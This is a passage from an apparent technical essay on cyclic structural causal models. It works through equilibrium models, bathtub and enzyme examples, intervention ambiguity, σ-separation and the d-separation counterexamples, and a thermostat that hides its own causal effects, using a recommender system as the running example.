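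White and Chalak's remedy is to give every variable two roles. A setting is a value that somebody chooses, and a response is the value that follows from the settings of other variables. The response of α to β is then well defined, and raising β from 0 to 1 lowers the best α by 2. The two equations need not hold at the same time. Drawing both responses in one graph produces a cycle, but White and Chalak regard the cycle as an artefact of superimposing two graphs, one for each response.

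If α and β are both free, the user of a settable system has to declare that they respond jointly and add a rule for choosing among the equally good pairs. White and Chalak prefer the pair that makes prediction easiest, β = 0 and α = 6. This rule is sensible for a computer program, but it comes from outside the equations, and a different rule would lead to different effects. Newer work by Bongers and colleagues also resolves part of White and Chalak's objection. It defines interventions without requiring a solution beforehand, so do(β = 1) gives α = 4 in an ordinary cyclic SCM too.

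For variables with finitely many values, Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, propose a general rule for assigning probabilities. They borrow the idea from quantum teleportation. Cut the loop at one variable and feed a random guess into the equations that use it. The model is now acyclic, so one can calculate what value the variable actually takes. Then discard every run in which the guess was wrong. The result doesn't depend on where one cuts the loop, and it comes to

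Pr(x) = (probability of noise for which x is a solution) / (average number of solutions)

When the model has exactly one solution for every noise value, the rule gives the usual distribution. It leaves the probabilities undefined only if the average number of solutions is zero. If the average is exactly 1, the joint distribution is still a product with one factor per variable, as in an acyclic model, even though the model may have two solutions for some noise values and none for others.

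For the loop X = A and A = X with two possible values, the rule gives each value a probability of one half. This is more a convention than a discovery about the system. If the two variables repeatedly copied each other, they would keep whatever common value they started with, so the true probabilities would depend on that starting value.

In another example from Ferradini and colleagues, X copies A if one fair coin lands heads and takes the opposite value if it lands tails, while A does the same with X and a second coin. There are two solutions when the coins agree and none when they differ. Under their rule, the coins therefore always agree, although the model specifies independent tosses. In a day-by-day version, X and A would keep changing forever when the coins differ, and the rule leaves those cases out. This may suit the causal loops that some physicists study in general relativity,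 which are part of the motivation for the work. It's less suitable for a recommender, where users who never settle still have to be counted. The rule also doesn't extend directly to continuous quantities such as interest, because a random guess would be exactly right with probability zero.

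## When does a model of the equilibrium predict interventions correctly?

A cyclic SCM can describe where a process comes to rest, if it does. Setting each variable's rate of change to zero in the process's differential equations gives such a description. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) gives conditions under which the result is an SCM that also predicts interventions correctly.

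### Setting the rates of change to zero

Suppose that the recommender and its user adjust continuously instead of once a day:

rate of change of X = r(0.5A + e_X − X)

rate of change of A = s(0.8X + e_A − A)

Each variable moves towards the value given by its equation in the cyclic model, at a speed set by r or s. When both variables stop changing, r and s drop out and the original two equations remain, so the cyclic model can't be used to predict how long an intervention will take to work.

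Deriving the equilibrium equations can also lose the information about which variable each one governs. For example, 0 = 0.5A + e_X − X can be solved for A just as well as for X. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equilibrium equation with the variable whose rate it came from, and do(A = 2) replaces the equation labelled A. They picture the intervention as an extra force that pulls A towards 2, and let this force grow without limit so that it overrides everything else that affects A.

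Turning the labelled equations into an SCM requires every variable to settle at a single value, wherever it starts, when its direct causes are held fixed. If this is true both before and after an intervention, intervening on the differential equations and then setting the rates to zero gives the same result as deriving the SCM first and then intervening on it. After an intervention, the system comes to rest at the SCM's solution only if all the variables also settle together. In the recommender with b = 3, each variable settles if the other is fixed, but they diverge when both can change, so the SCM is right about do(A = 2) but wrong about the undisturbed service.

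A system of rabbits and wolves can fail both requirements. Let the rabbit population R change at the rate R(2 − W) and the wolf population W at the rate W(R − 3). At an equilibrium where neither population is zero, the rabbits' equation fixes W at 2 and the wolves' equation fixes R at 3. Nonzero populations that start anywhere else circle around these values forever. If someone holds the wolves at 2.5, the rabbits die out, and at 1.5, the rabbits multiply without limit. Mooij and colleagues give extinction as the outcome in both cases, which seems to be a slip. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) gives the correct outcomes for the same system.

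Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *From Random Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, extend the derivation to systems with noise, random starting values and several resting points. Their SCM gives each variable the equation

X = X + (rate of change of X)

which holds exactly when the rate is zero. Every resting point that the system reaches is a solution of this SCM. In the other direction the result is weaker. Every solution is a resting point for a system that starts exactly there, and this includes unstable ones, such as the interest of −2 in the recommender with b = 3. The noise must also settle down, so the derivation covers permanent differences between users but not fresh noise every day. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) calls the conditions for deriving structural equations from differential equations "fairly restrictive", and an ordinary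 bathtub is enough to break some of them.

### The bathtub

Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon introduced the bathtub example in 1994, and Mooij uses a simplified version. Water runs in from a tap at a constant rate and leaves through an open drain. Once the tub has come to rest, and with units that make the physical constants disappear,

(1) outflow = inflow

(2) outflow = drain area × √pressure

(3) pressure = gravity × depth

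Let the inflow be 2, the drain area 1 and gravity 10. These three come from outside the system, and the unknowns are outflow, pressure and depth.

Simon's causal ordering starts with equation (1), where outflow is the only unknown and equals 2. That leaves pressure as the only unknown in equation (2), which becomes 2 = √pressure, so pressure is 4. Equation (3) then gives a depth of 0.4. The causal order is outflow, then pressure, then depth.

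When the water level is steady, the tub must lose water exactly as fast as it gains it, whatever the size of the drain. That rate and the size of the drain determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the depth. This order seems backwards because, over a few seconds, deeper water does press harder on the drain and push more water out.

The ordering correctly predicts the effects of changes to the outside inputs. If a plumber doubles the drain area, the outflow jumps from 2 to 4, the water level falls, and the outflow drops back to 2 as the pressure reaches 1 and the depth 0.1. The drain has no lasting effect on outflow, so the ordering has no arrow from drain to outflow. Blom and Mooij, in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, study such temporary responses under the name perfect adaptation, which can also mislead methods that learn graphs from data.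 Gravity enters the ordering only at the last step, so it affects only the depth. On Mars, where gravity is about 3.7, the tub with its original drain would fill to 1.08, with the same pressure and outflow as on Earth.

### Three ways to set the depth

Suppose that someone wants the depth to be 0.1. A hard intervention could replace any of three equations with depth = 0.1. Mooij works through each choice and gives a physical procedure for it.

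| Equation replaced | Outflow | Pressure | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) outflow = inflow | 1 | 1 | Cut the tub off at a height of 0.1 and let it overflow |
| (2) outflow = drain area × √pressure | 2 | 1 | Block the drain, pipe the inflow straight to the outlet and keep the tub filled to 0.1 |
| (3) pressure = gravity × depth | 2 | 4 | Seal the tub with a lid at a height of 0.1 and keep it completely full |

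In the cut tub, the drain carries 1 unit of water and the other unit spills over the rim. The order of causes is also reversed, since the height of the rim now determines the pressure and the pressure determines the outflow. In the tub with the blocked drain, the water still presses on the bottom, but the pressure is no longer related to the outflow. The lid on the sealed tub allows a higher pressure than such shallow water could produce by itself.

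The depth is 0.1 every time, but the outflow and pressure differ, so do(depth = 0.1) is ambiguous. An SCM can't represent the difference because it has only one equation for each variable, and so only one way to set the depth.

Halving the inflow, doubling the drain area or quadrupling gravity could also produce the same three sets of values, but none of these changes holds the depth fixed. If someone doubles the drain area and later doubles the inflow, the depth returns to 0.4, whereas water in a cut tub never rises above the rim.

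*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues more generally that a causal model makes predictions about the real world only once we have specified which actions correspond to which interventions in the model. For the bathtub, "set the depth to 0.1" doesn't specify the action precisely enough.

### Naming the equation

The remedy is to write do(f: X = x), which means "replace equation f with X = x". *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) proposed this notation, and Mooij builds a fuller framework around it, which he calls bipartite graphical causal models. The graph has a node for each variable and each equation, and a line joins each variable to every equation that contains it.

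Causal ordering then adds directions. A computer pairs each equation with a different unknown that appears in it, for instance (1) with outflow, (2) with pressure and (3) with depth. It groups equations that must be solved jointly, along with their unknowns. It then draws arrows from each group's variables to the later equations that use them. In the bathtub, unlike the recommender, each group contains one equation and one variable. The groups are the same whichever pairing the computer finds.

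The bathtub has three equations and three unknowns, so there are nine possible hard interventions that replace one equation with a fixed value for one unknown. Six of them have a solution. One can set depth by replacing any of the equations, pressure by replacing (1) or (2), and outflow only by replacing (1). If one replaces (2) with outflow = 1, for example, the new equation contradicts (1), which still requires an outflow of 2. Physically, if a pump removes 1 unit a minute while 2 units run in, the tub never reaches equilibrium. An SCM can represent at most three of the six interventions, one for each variable.

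The ambiguity isn't peculiar to plumbing. In the earlier market, with demand 10 − P and supply P, a price of 3 could mean any of the following:

- Replacing the condition that supply equals demand gives the familiar price cap, with its shortage of 4.
- Replacing the supply equation gives a demand and supply of 7. A government could do this by importing whatever domestic producers won't sell at that price.
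- Replacing the demand equation gives a demand and supply of 3, as rationing would.

The same is true of the recommender. Take a user with e_X = 1 and e_A = 0. If engineers replace the service's rule with A = 2, the user's interest settles at 2. If a cycling brand instead advertises to this user until the service shows 2 units, the service's rule, A = 0.8X, is still in force, so interest must be 2.5. In an SCM, do(A = 2) always means replacing the service's rule, which is a different intervention from influencing what an agent observes until it does what one wants.

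Mooij's argument that do(f: X = x) describes real interventions relies mainly on the bathtub example, where he finds a procedure for all six interventions that have a solution. Some of these procedures are rather contrived. Setting the pressure by replacing equation (2), for example, requires blocking the drain, rerouting the inflow, installing a second tap and fitting a relief valve. The example is good evidence that the distinction has physical meaning, but it doesn't show that every equation in every system can be replaced on its own. Using the notation also requires knowing the equations.

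### When the starting point matters

Setting the rates to zero can also lose information about where a system started. Blom and colleagues show this with a basic biochemical reaction. A free enzyme binds to a substrate to form a complex, which then releases a product and frees the enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and the product drains away.

The enzyme is always either free or bound, and its total amount never changes. The rates of change of free enzyme and complex are therefore the same expression with opposite signs, and setting both to zero gives the same equation twice. As a result, the equilibrium equations do not specify the total amount of enzyme.

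But the total matters. With the reaction rates from one of Blom and colleagues' simulations, the complex settles at 0.36, and the amounts of substrate and free enzyme multiply to 0.51. The rest depends on how much enzyme there was at the start:

| Total enzyme | Free enzyme at rest | Substrate at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.31 |

Both rows satisfy the equilibrium equations. Blom and colleagues prove that no SCM with only the four concentrations as its variables can give the right resting point under every intervention. Each concentration's resting value when the other three are held fixed determines its structural equation. None of the four equations obtained this way contains the total, so the resulting SCM has many solutions and nothing in it determines which one is the right resting point.

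Bongers and Mooij present the same reaction as a success for SCMs. Every equilibrium is a solution of the SCM, and the graph correctly predicts that once someone fixes the amount of complex, changing the substrate has no effect on the product. The two accounts are compatible, because the SCM describes the possible equilibria and some of the effects of interventions but doesn't determine which equilibrium a given test tube will reach.

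Blom and colleagues propose causal constraints models instead. Such a model is a list of equations, each with an explicit list of the interventions under which it still holds. For the enzyme, one constraint is

free enzyme + complex = total at the start

which holds unless someone intervenes on the free enzyme or the complex. A structural equation is the special case of a constraint that holds until someone intervenes on its own variable. At the other extreme are laws that hold under every intervention. For a gas in a rigid container, pressure is proportional to temperature. An SCM would let someone set the pressure and the temperature to incompatible values, while a causal constraints model correctly has no solution in that case.

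A causal constraints model exists for every system of differential equations whose path is unique for each starting point and each hard intervention. But the model in the proof records the outcome separately for every set of variables that someone might fix, so it is more like a lookup table than an explanation. Shorter models, like the one for the enzyme, take more work to find. Blom and colleagues also note that their framework lacks the intuitive graphs of SCMs.

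Mooij arranges the different kinds of model in a hierarchy, in which each kind can represent everything that the one before it can:

1. causal Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to an acyclic graph without specifying noise terms
2. acyclic SCMs
3. simple SCMs, which are uniquely solvable for every subset of their variables
4. SCMs in general
5. bipartite graphical causal models
6. causal constraints models

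Each step up the list tends to give up some convenience, so a more general model isn't always better. Bipartite models are a compromise that can handle the bathtub and still have a graph to reason with. The choice also depends on what the model is for. For example, Blom and colleagues show that an ordinary SCM for the substrate, free enzyme and product is enough if nobody can intervene on the complex.

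### Clamping and letting go

In 2003 Denver Dash raised a more basic objection to equilibrium models. For some systems, intervening on the system and then letting it reach equilibrium gives a different result from deriving the equilibrium model first and then intervening on the model.

The bathtub is such a system. Away from equilibrium, the depth changes at a rate proportional to inflow − outflow. If someone holds the depth at 0.1 and waits, the pressure and outflow both become 1. But in the equilibrium order, outflow determines pressure and pressure determines depth, so do(depth = 0.1) only removes the arrow into depth and leaves the pressure at 4 and the outflow at 2. In Mooij's notation, holding the depth in the moving system replaces equation (1), which came from the depth's rate of change. Intervening in the equilibrium order instead replaces equation (3), which is used to solve for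 depth in that order.

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf proved that, under certain conditions, intervening and then finding the equilibrium gives the same result as finding the equilibrium and then intervening. The bathtub doesn't meet these conditions, which imply that each variable appears in the equation for its own rate of change. Depth affects its own rate of change only through the outflow, so if someone held the outflow at 1, the depth would rise forever.

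Bongers and Mooij's construction handles the tub correctly. It gives the equation depth = depth + inflow − outflow, which stays labelled as the equation for depth, so do(depth = 0.1) gives an outflow and a pressure of 1, as it should. Predictions can be wrong when the labels are lost, which happens if someone works out a causal order from the unlabelled equations or learns a graph from measurements of many tubs at equilibrium.

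Dash concluded that models of this kind are inadequate. He relied on what he and Marek Druzdzel had called the Manipulation Postulate, the principle that a causal model should contain no variable for which it makes false predictions about interventions. If the postulate is right, the problem is serious, because the usual learning methods would produce these faulty models from equilibrium data.

In *Intervening and Letting Go*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger rejects the postulate. His main example is a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston, where pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. If the piston can move, the weight on it sets the pressure, and temperature and pressure determine the volume. If someone clamps the piston, temperature and volume determine the pressure instead.

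Let the constant of proportionality be 1, the pressure 2 and the temperature 4, which makes the volume 2. If someone then clamps the piston and doubles the temperature to 8, the pressure rises to 4. The equilibrium model for the movable piston wrongly predicts a pressure of 2, because in that model the weight still sets the pressure after do(volume = 2).

Weinberger replies that the model for the clamped piston has a matching weakness, because it can't predict what will happen when someone releases the piston. He calls this action "letting go" and argues that it is as physical as intervening. Clamping or releasing the piston changes which model applies, so a model of the movable piston shouldn't have to describe a clamped one. The movable-piston model correctly predicts the effects of heating the gas or adding weight to the piston, and Weinberger sees no reason to prefer a model that correctly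 predicts the effects of clamping but can't predict those of letting go.

This seems right as an answer to the claim that equilibrium models are simply false. It is less useful to someone who has learned a graph from equilibrium data and wants to use it, because the graph doesn't indicate which interventions would make its predictions fail. In the bathtub example, one needs to know that equation (1) comes from the changing depth, and data from tubs at equilibrium don't show this.

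The distinction also matters for controllers. In a later paper, *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, Weinberger (2025) argues that typical feedback controllers don't hold a variable constant, though people often describe them that way, and that intervening on the variable would be something different. A thermostat, for instance, reacts only after the temperature has drifted a little. This fits well with Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf's picture of an intervention as an ever stronger pull towards a target. A controller becomes equivalent to a hard intervention only in the limit of an infinitely strong pull.

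### Matching interventions between two models

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a precise definition of when a detailed model and a simpler one agree. It needs two translations. One, τ, turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. The other, ω, turns each permitted intervention i on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed model if, for every permitted i,

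distribution of τ(X) after i = distribution of Y after do(ω(i))

where X and Y stand for all the variables of the detailed and the simple model. The translation ω must also reach every intervention that the simple model allows, and it must respect the way interventions build on each other. If one detailed intervention does everything that another does and fixes further variables as well, its translation has to include the other's translation.

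Total cholesterol is an example of a failure. It includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can increase total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart. No single intervention on total cholesterol can represent both diets, which is why early studies of how total cholesterol affects heart disease contradicted each other.

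The same test applies to the bathtub. Cutting the tub, rerouting the water and fitting a lid all produce a depth of 0.1, but no single distribution of outflow and pressure matches all three. A model that assigns one distribution to do(depth = 0.1) can therefore be exact for one of these procedures but not for all three.

In the recommender example, the detailed model is the day-by-day process with constant noise, and τ maps each trajectory of X and A to the values they approach in the long run. Holding recommendations at 2 every day and holding them at 2 from next month onwards both translate into do(A = 2), because they lead to the same long-run values. Setting them to 2 for a single day translates into no intervention, because the effect dies out. The equilibrium model is exact for these interventions.

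If we add a schedule that shows 1 unit and 3 units on alternate days, the user's interest keeps alternating too, so there are no long-run values to translate. Such a schedule needs a model in which values can keep changing over time. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) develops SCMs of this kind, which include the models of a fixed equilibrium as a special case.

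## Which independences does a feedback loop imply?

In an acyclic model with independent noise terms, d-separation is valid whatever the equations are, but in a model with a loop, its validity depends on the equations. Two models can have the same cyclic graph and a unique solution each, yet d-separation can be valid for one and invalid for the other.

The standard example has four variables. X₃ and X₄ cause each other, X₁ causes X₃, and X₂ causes X₄:

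X₁ → X₃ ⇄ X₄ ← X₂

In the recommender, X₃ could be a user's interest in cycling and X₄ the amount of cycling video shown. X₁ is then something that affects that interest, such as having a friend who races, and X₂ something that affects the recommendations, such as a batch of new uploads.

### Applying d-separation to the loop

Two paths connect X₁ and X₂, because there are two arrows between X₃ and X₄:

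- X₁ → X₃ → X₄ ← X₂
- X₁ → X₃ ← X₄ ← X₂

The collider is X₄ on the first path and X₃ on the second. If we know neither X₃ nor X₄, the colliders block both paths, so X₁ and X₂ are independent. If we know only X₃, the second path opens, and if we know only X₄, the first path opens. If we know both, the colliders no longer block the paths, but the non-colliders do, X₃ on the first path and X₄ on the second. So d-separation implies that X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₃ and X₄.

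For linear models this is correct. Suppose that

X₃ = X₁ + 0.5X₄ + e₃

X₄ = X₂ + 0.8X₃ + e₄

If a user has X₃ = 2 and X₄ = 3, then X₁ + e₃ = 0.5 and X₂ + e₄ = 1.4. Learning X₁ reveals e₃ but nothing about X₂. Spirtes (1995) proved in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models* that d-separation is valid for all linear models with independent noise terms, whether cyclic or acyclic. He also noted that no acyclic graph, even one with extra variables, implies exactly the same independences as this loop does in linear models.

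In an acyclic model, each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. This property fails in models with loops, even linear ones. Here the direct causes of X₄ are X₂ and X₃, but X₄ still depends on X₁ given both, because X₃ is a linear combination of X₁, X₄ and e₃.

### A loop that d-separation gets wrong

Spirtes also gave a non-linear model with the same graph:

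X₃ = X₁X₄ + e₃

X₄ = X₂X₃ + e₄

X₁, X₂, e₃ and e₄ are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. In the recommender, X₁ would now be how strongly the user reacts to the videos, and X₂ how strongly the service reacts to the user's interest. They take the place of the fixed 0.5 and 0.8. The solution is

X₃ = (e₃ + X₁e₄) / (1 − X₁X₂)

X₄ = (e₄ + X₂e₃) / (1 − X₁X₂)

and the joint density is

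p(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = φ(x₁) φ(x₂) φ(x₃ − x₁x₄) φ(x₄ − x₂x₃) |1 − x₁x₂|

where φ is the standard normal density. If X₁ and X₂ were independent given the other two, one could write this as a product in which no factor contains both x₁ and x₂. The last factor makes that impossible. (Spirtes's paper has the reciprocal of this factor, which seems to be a slip, but his conclusion is the same.)

A simpler version shows where the factor comes from. Let X₁ and X₂ each be 0 or 0.8, as if decided by two separate coin tosses, and look at users whose interest and recommendations are both very close to zero, the average. In all four groups, this requires e₃ and e₄ to be close to zero. But when X₁ and X₂ are both 0.8, the loop amplifies the noise and spreads users over an area 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8 times as large, so fewer of them are near any given point. The relative numbers of users near the average are:

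| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ = 0.8 | 1 | 0.36 |

Among these average users, the service reacts strongly to half of those with X₁ = 0, but to only 0.36/1.36 ≈ 26% of those with X₁ = 0.8.

Knowing X₃ and X₄ doesn't stop the loop, and the loop's amplification depends on X₁ and X₂ together. Setting X₃ and X₄ by a hard intervention would stop the loop and leave X₁ and X₂ independent. A linear loop also amplifies noise, but by the same amount whatever the values of X₁ and X₂, so the corresponding factor is a constant (0.6 in the example above) and creates no dependence.

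The unrolled graph gives another explanation. Suppose that X₁, X₂ and the noise stay constant while interest and recommendations adjust from day to day. If we know only today's values, the path

X₁ → X₃ yesterday → X₄ today ← X₂

is open, because today's X₄ is a known collider and yesterday's X₃ is unknown. Knowing the values on every day would block all such paths. A cyclic model contains only the resting values, so conditioning on its X₃ and X₄ leaves out the history.

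### σ-separation

*Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Forré and Mooij, 2017) introduced a stricter rule, σ-separation, for models like this one. It relies on strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of variables in which each can be reached from every other along the arrows. In the example, these are {X₁}, {X₂} and {X₃, X₄}.

Take a path between two variables that are not in Z. The set Z σ-blocks the path if either

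- the path passes through a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z, or
- the path passes through a non-collider that is in Z, and at least one arrow on the path leads from it to a variable in a different strongly connected component.

Z σ-separates two variables if it σ-blocks every path between them. σ-separation differs from d-separation only in its condition for non-colliders. In an acyclic graph, each variable is its own component, so every arrow leads to a different component and the two rules agree. In a cyclic graph, σ-separation still implies d-separation, but the converse does not always hold.

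Suppose again that we know X₃ and X₄. On the path X₁ → X₃ → X₄ ← X₂, the non-collider X₃ points to X₄, which is in the same component, so X₃ doesn't block the path. X₄ is a known collider, so it doesn't block the path either. The other path is open for the same reason, with X₃ and X₄ swapped. So X₁ and X₂ are not σ-separated given X₃ and X₄, and σ-separation doesn't rule out the dependence in Spirtes's model. If we know neither X₃ nor X₄, the colliders still block both paths.

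A variable in a loop can still block a path that leaves the loop. If the recommendations (X₄) also cause clicks, and clicks are outside X₄'s component, then clicks are σ-separated from both X₁ and X₂ given X₄. No conditioning set σ-separates two variables in the same loop, because a directed path inside the loop always connects them and none of its arrows leads outside.

### Turning the loop into an acyclic graph

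One can also check σ-separation by applying ordinary d-separation to a different graph, which Forré and Mooij call the acyclification. To build it:

1. Delete the arrows inside each strongly connected component.
2. If an outside variable has an arrow to any member of a component, give it arrows to all the members.
3. Join the members of each component with double-headed arrows, as if they had a hidden common cause.

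In the example, X₁ and X₂ now each have arrows to both X₃ and X₄, and a double-headed arrow joins X₃ and X₄. Both X₃ and X₄ are colliders between X₁ and X₂, so knowing either or both of them makes X₁ and X₂ dependent.

This construction follows from the solved equations, in which X₃ and X₄ each depend on X₁, X₂, e₃ and e₄. Bongers and colleagues show that replacing a loop's equations with their solution gives an acyclic SCM with the same distribution, provided that each component has a unique solution. However, the acyclic model doesn't preserve the effects of interventions. In it, do(X₃ = 2) has no effect on X₄, whereas in the real loop, changing interest (X₃) changes what the service shows (X₄).

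Forré and Mooij's construction generalises Spirtes's 1995 "collapsed graph", which connects the members of a loop with ordinary arrows in an arbitrary order. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) uses acyclifications with ordinary arrows to extend methods for choosing which variables to adjust for when estimating a causal effect. A variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all others irrelevant for predicting it, is the same in the cyclic graph as in its acyclification.

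### When the rules are valid

σ-separation implies independence in any SCM that is uniquely solvable for each strongly connected component. Uniqueness is essential. Bongers and colleagues give the example of two equations, X = X and Y = Y, with no arrow between the variables. Each equation allows any value, so one solution sets Y equal to a random X, which makes the two completely dependent.

A hard intervention can break up a component and leave a smaller loop without a unique solution, as fixing the limiter did in the earlier three-variable example. Simple SCMs avoid this problem by definition. σ-separation is valid for them in the undisturbed system, after any hard intervention and for counterfactuals. Spirtes's model isn't quite simple, because its loop has no unique solution when X₁X₂ = 1. But the version with only the values 0 and 0.8 is simple, so d-separation can fail even in simple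 models.

Researchers have extended Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of interventions, and other results, to simple SCMs by replacing d-separation with σ-separation. Learning a graph from data also requires a converse assumption, σ-faithfulness.

The stronger rule, d-separation, needs stronger conditions. A linear SCM satisfies them if it has a unique solution, every equation contains noise and the noise has a joint density. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. For discrete variables, it took two attempts to find the right condition.

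### Pearl and Dechter's theorem and Neal's counterexample

Pearl and Dechter (1996), in *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, argued that d-separation is valid for variables with finitely many values, as long as the equations have exactly one solution for every value of the noise. They illustrated this with the same four-variable graph. In their model X₁, X₂, e₃ and e₄ are each 0 or 1. One switch is on if X₁ or e₃ is 1, and another is on if X₂ or e₄ is 1. The switches determine how X₃ and X₄, which range from 1 to 4, respond to each other:

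| First switch | Second switch | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 4 | 4 |
| on | off | 4 | 3 |
| off | on | 3 | 4 |
| off | off | 2 | 2 |

X₃ and X₄ therefore reveal the positions of both switches. Once we know them, we can learn more about e₃ from X₁, but nothing about X₂. The loop can't spread users over a larger area as it can in the continuous model, so there is no amplification factor.

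The theorem is true for this graph but not for all graphs. Neal (2000), in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, gave a counterexample with seven variables, one of which he notes is unnecessary. Without it, the model has two fair coins, C and D, with values 0 and 1, and two variables that copy each other, M = N and N = M. The last two variables, P and Q, obey the following rule:

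- If M + C + D is even, P = 0 and Q = 0.
- If M + C + D is odd, P = 1 − Q and Q = P.

The odd case is contradictory, so M + C + D must be even. M is therefore 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they agree, and the model has exactly one solution for every result of the coin tosses.

The coins are d-separated given M, because they are connected only through P and Q, which are unobserved colliders. But if M = 0, the coins must agree, so they are completely dependent.

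Pearl and Dechter's proof assumed that, when studying some of the variables, one can ignore the equations of all variables that don't affect them. Neither P nor Q affects M, C or D, but their equations are needed to determine M, because the equations for M and N alone have two solutions and only the equations for P and Q rule one out.

In response, Pearl suggested to Neal the extra requirement that, for at least one order of updating, repeatedly updating the variables from their equations leads to the unique solution from any starting point. Neal's example fails this requirement because P and Q can keep flipping forever. Pearl and Dechter had treated having a unique solution as equivalent to being stable, but this equivalence also fails for the recommender with b = 3.

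Forré and Mooij proved a corrected theorem with a condition that doesn't involve dynamics. If a set of variables includes all the direct and indirect causes of its members, the equations for that set must have exactly one solution on their own. M and N form such a set and fail the condition.

Pearl and Dechter had also hoped that violations of d-separation would be mild in continuous systems that a discrete simulation approximates well. Neal replied that making the variables discrete only changes the form of the problem, because the equations may then have several solutions or none. For example, if we round X₃ and X₄ to a fine grid in the recommender with X₁ = X₂ = 0.8, the equations have about 2.8 solutions on average for each value of the noise, however fine the grid is. This is also the factor by which the continuous loop spreads users out.

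### A rule for models without a unique solution

Ferradini and colleagues prove a separation theorem that applies to variables with finitely many values and doesn't require a unique solution. It builds on their rule of cutting each loop, guessing a value at random, and keeping only the runs where the guess matches the value calculated from it. Keeping only those runs is conditioning on a collider, because whether the two values match depends on both of them.

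Their criterion, p-separation, represents this with a variable T for each cut, which records whether the guess was correct. Two sets of variables are p-separated given Z if at least one way of cutting the loops leaves them d-separated given Z and all the Ts. Under their probability rule, p-separated variables are always independent. If variables aren't p-separated, they are dependent in at least one model with that graph. The criterion applies whenever their rule does, and it correctly allows for the dependence between Neal's coins.

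In the four-variable graph, p-separation and σ-separation give opposite results. If we cut the loop at X₃, T is a descendant of X₃, so conditioning on T opens the path X₁ → X₃ ← X₄ ← X₂ even if we condition on neither X₃ nor X₄. If we also condition on both, they block every path between X₁ and X₂.

| Kind of model | X₁ and X₂ | X₁ and X₂ given X₃ and X₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, under the conditions above | independent | independent |
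| Discrete, under the corrected condition | independent | independent |
| Simple SCMs in general | independent | may be dependent |
| Finitely many values, under Ferradini and colleagues' rule | may be dependent | independent |

The last row reflects how their rule counts solutions. In the finely rounded recommender, users with X₁ = X₂ = 0.8 count about 2.8 times as much as the others because their equations have more solutions. Under the rule, about 74% of users with X₁ = 0.8 therefore also have X₂ = 0.8, although a coin toss decided X₂. The theorem is correct, but its usefulness depends on the probability rule, which here contradicts how the service was set up.

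### Choosing stable predictors

These rules also matter for prediction when conditions change. Suppose a company wants to estimate X₁, how strongly users react to videos, from their interest and the recommendations they get, and plans to change X₂, how strongly the service reacts to interest. In the example above, the chance that an average user has X₁ = 0.8 is 50% when X₂ = 0 and 26% when X₂ = 0.8, although d-separation implies that the relationship between X₁ and the two predictors stays the same. A predictor trained on the old service would be wrong about the new one.

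*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) uses σ-separation to find predictors that avoid this problem. A stable blanket is the smallest set of predictors that keeps the same relationship with the outcome across interventions and retains all the relevant information from the predictors that are safe to use. Xiang treats each strongly connected component as a unit because its members play similar roles in the graph. A variable can therefore be a valuable predictor even if no arrow connects it to the outcome.

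If the company instead wants to predict clicks, and only the recommendations cause clicks directly, X₄ alone is a stable predictor. Changing X₂ changes how much cycling the service shows, but not how users respond to a given amount. Xiang's main results assume that nobody intervenes directly on the outcome or on variables linked to it by hidden common causes. Applying them also requires knowing the graph, including which variables form a loop.

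## Why can a good controller hide its own effects from the data?

Learning a causal graph from data usually relies on faithfulness (no independences beyond those the graph implies), and a good thermostat violates it. The heater runs a lot on cold days and stays off on mild ones, but the room is always at 20 degrees. Someone who knew nothing about heating could study the records and conclude that neither the heater nor the weather affects the room's temperature.

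### The arithmetic of a thermostat

Let T be the room's temperature, measured from the target, and H the heater's output. Let d be the disturbance, meaning the weather and everything else that warms or cools the room. Then

T = bH + d

where b is the effect of one unit of heat. The thermostat reads T + n, where n is its sensing error. It turns the heater up while the reading is below zero and down while the reading is above zero, so the heater stops changing only when T + n = 0. Substituting this into the first equation gives

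T = −n

H = −(d + n)/b

Once the room has settled, its temperature depends only on the sensing error. Suppose that d has a standard deviation of 1 and n has a standard deviation of 0.1, that they are independent, and that both stay constant for long enough each day for the room to settle. The correlations across many days are:

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Heater and temperature | 0.10 |
| Weather and temperature | 0 |
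| Heater and weather | −0.995 |

These numbers are the same for every positive b, because a heater that is twice as powerful runs half as much. The slope of T on H is 0.0099b, about a hundredth of the true effect. With a sensor ten times as accurate, the correlation between heater and temperature falls to 0.01. An analyst would need about 38,000 days of records, instead of about 390, for a 50% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% level.

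### The best response leaves no correlation

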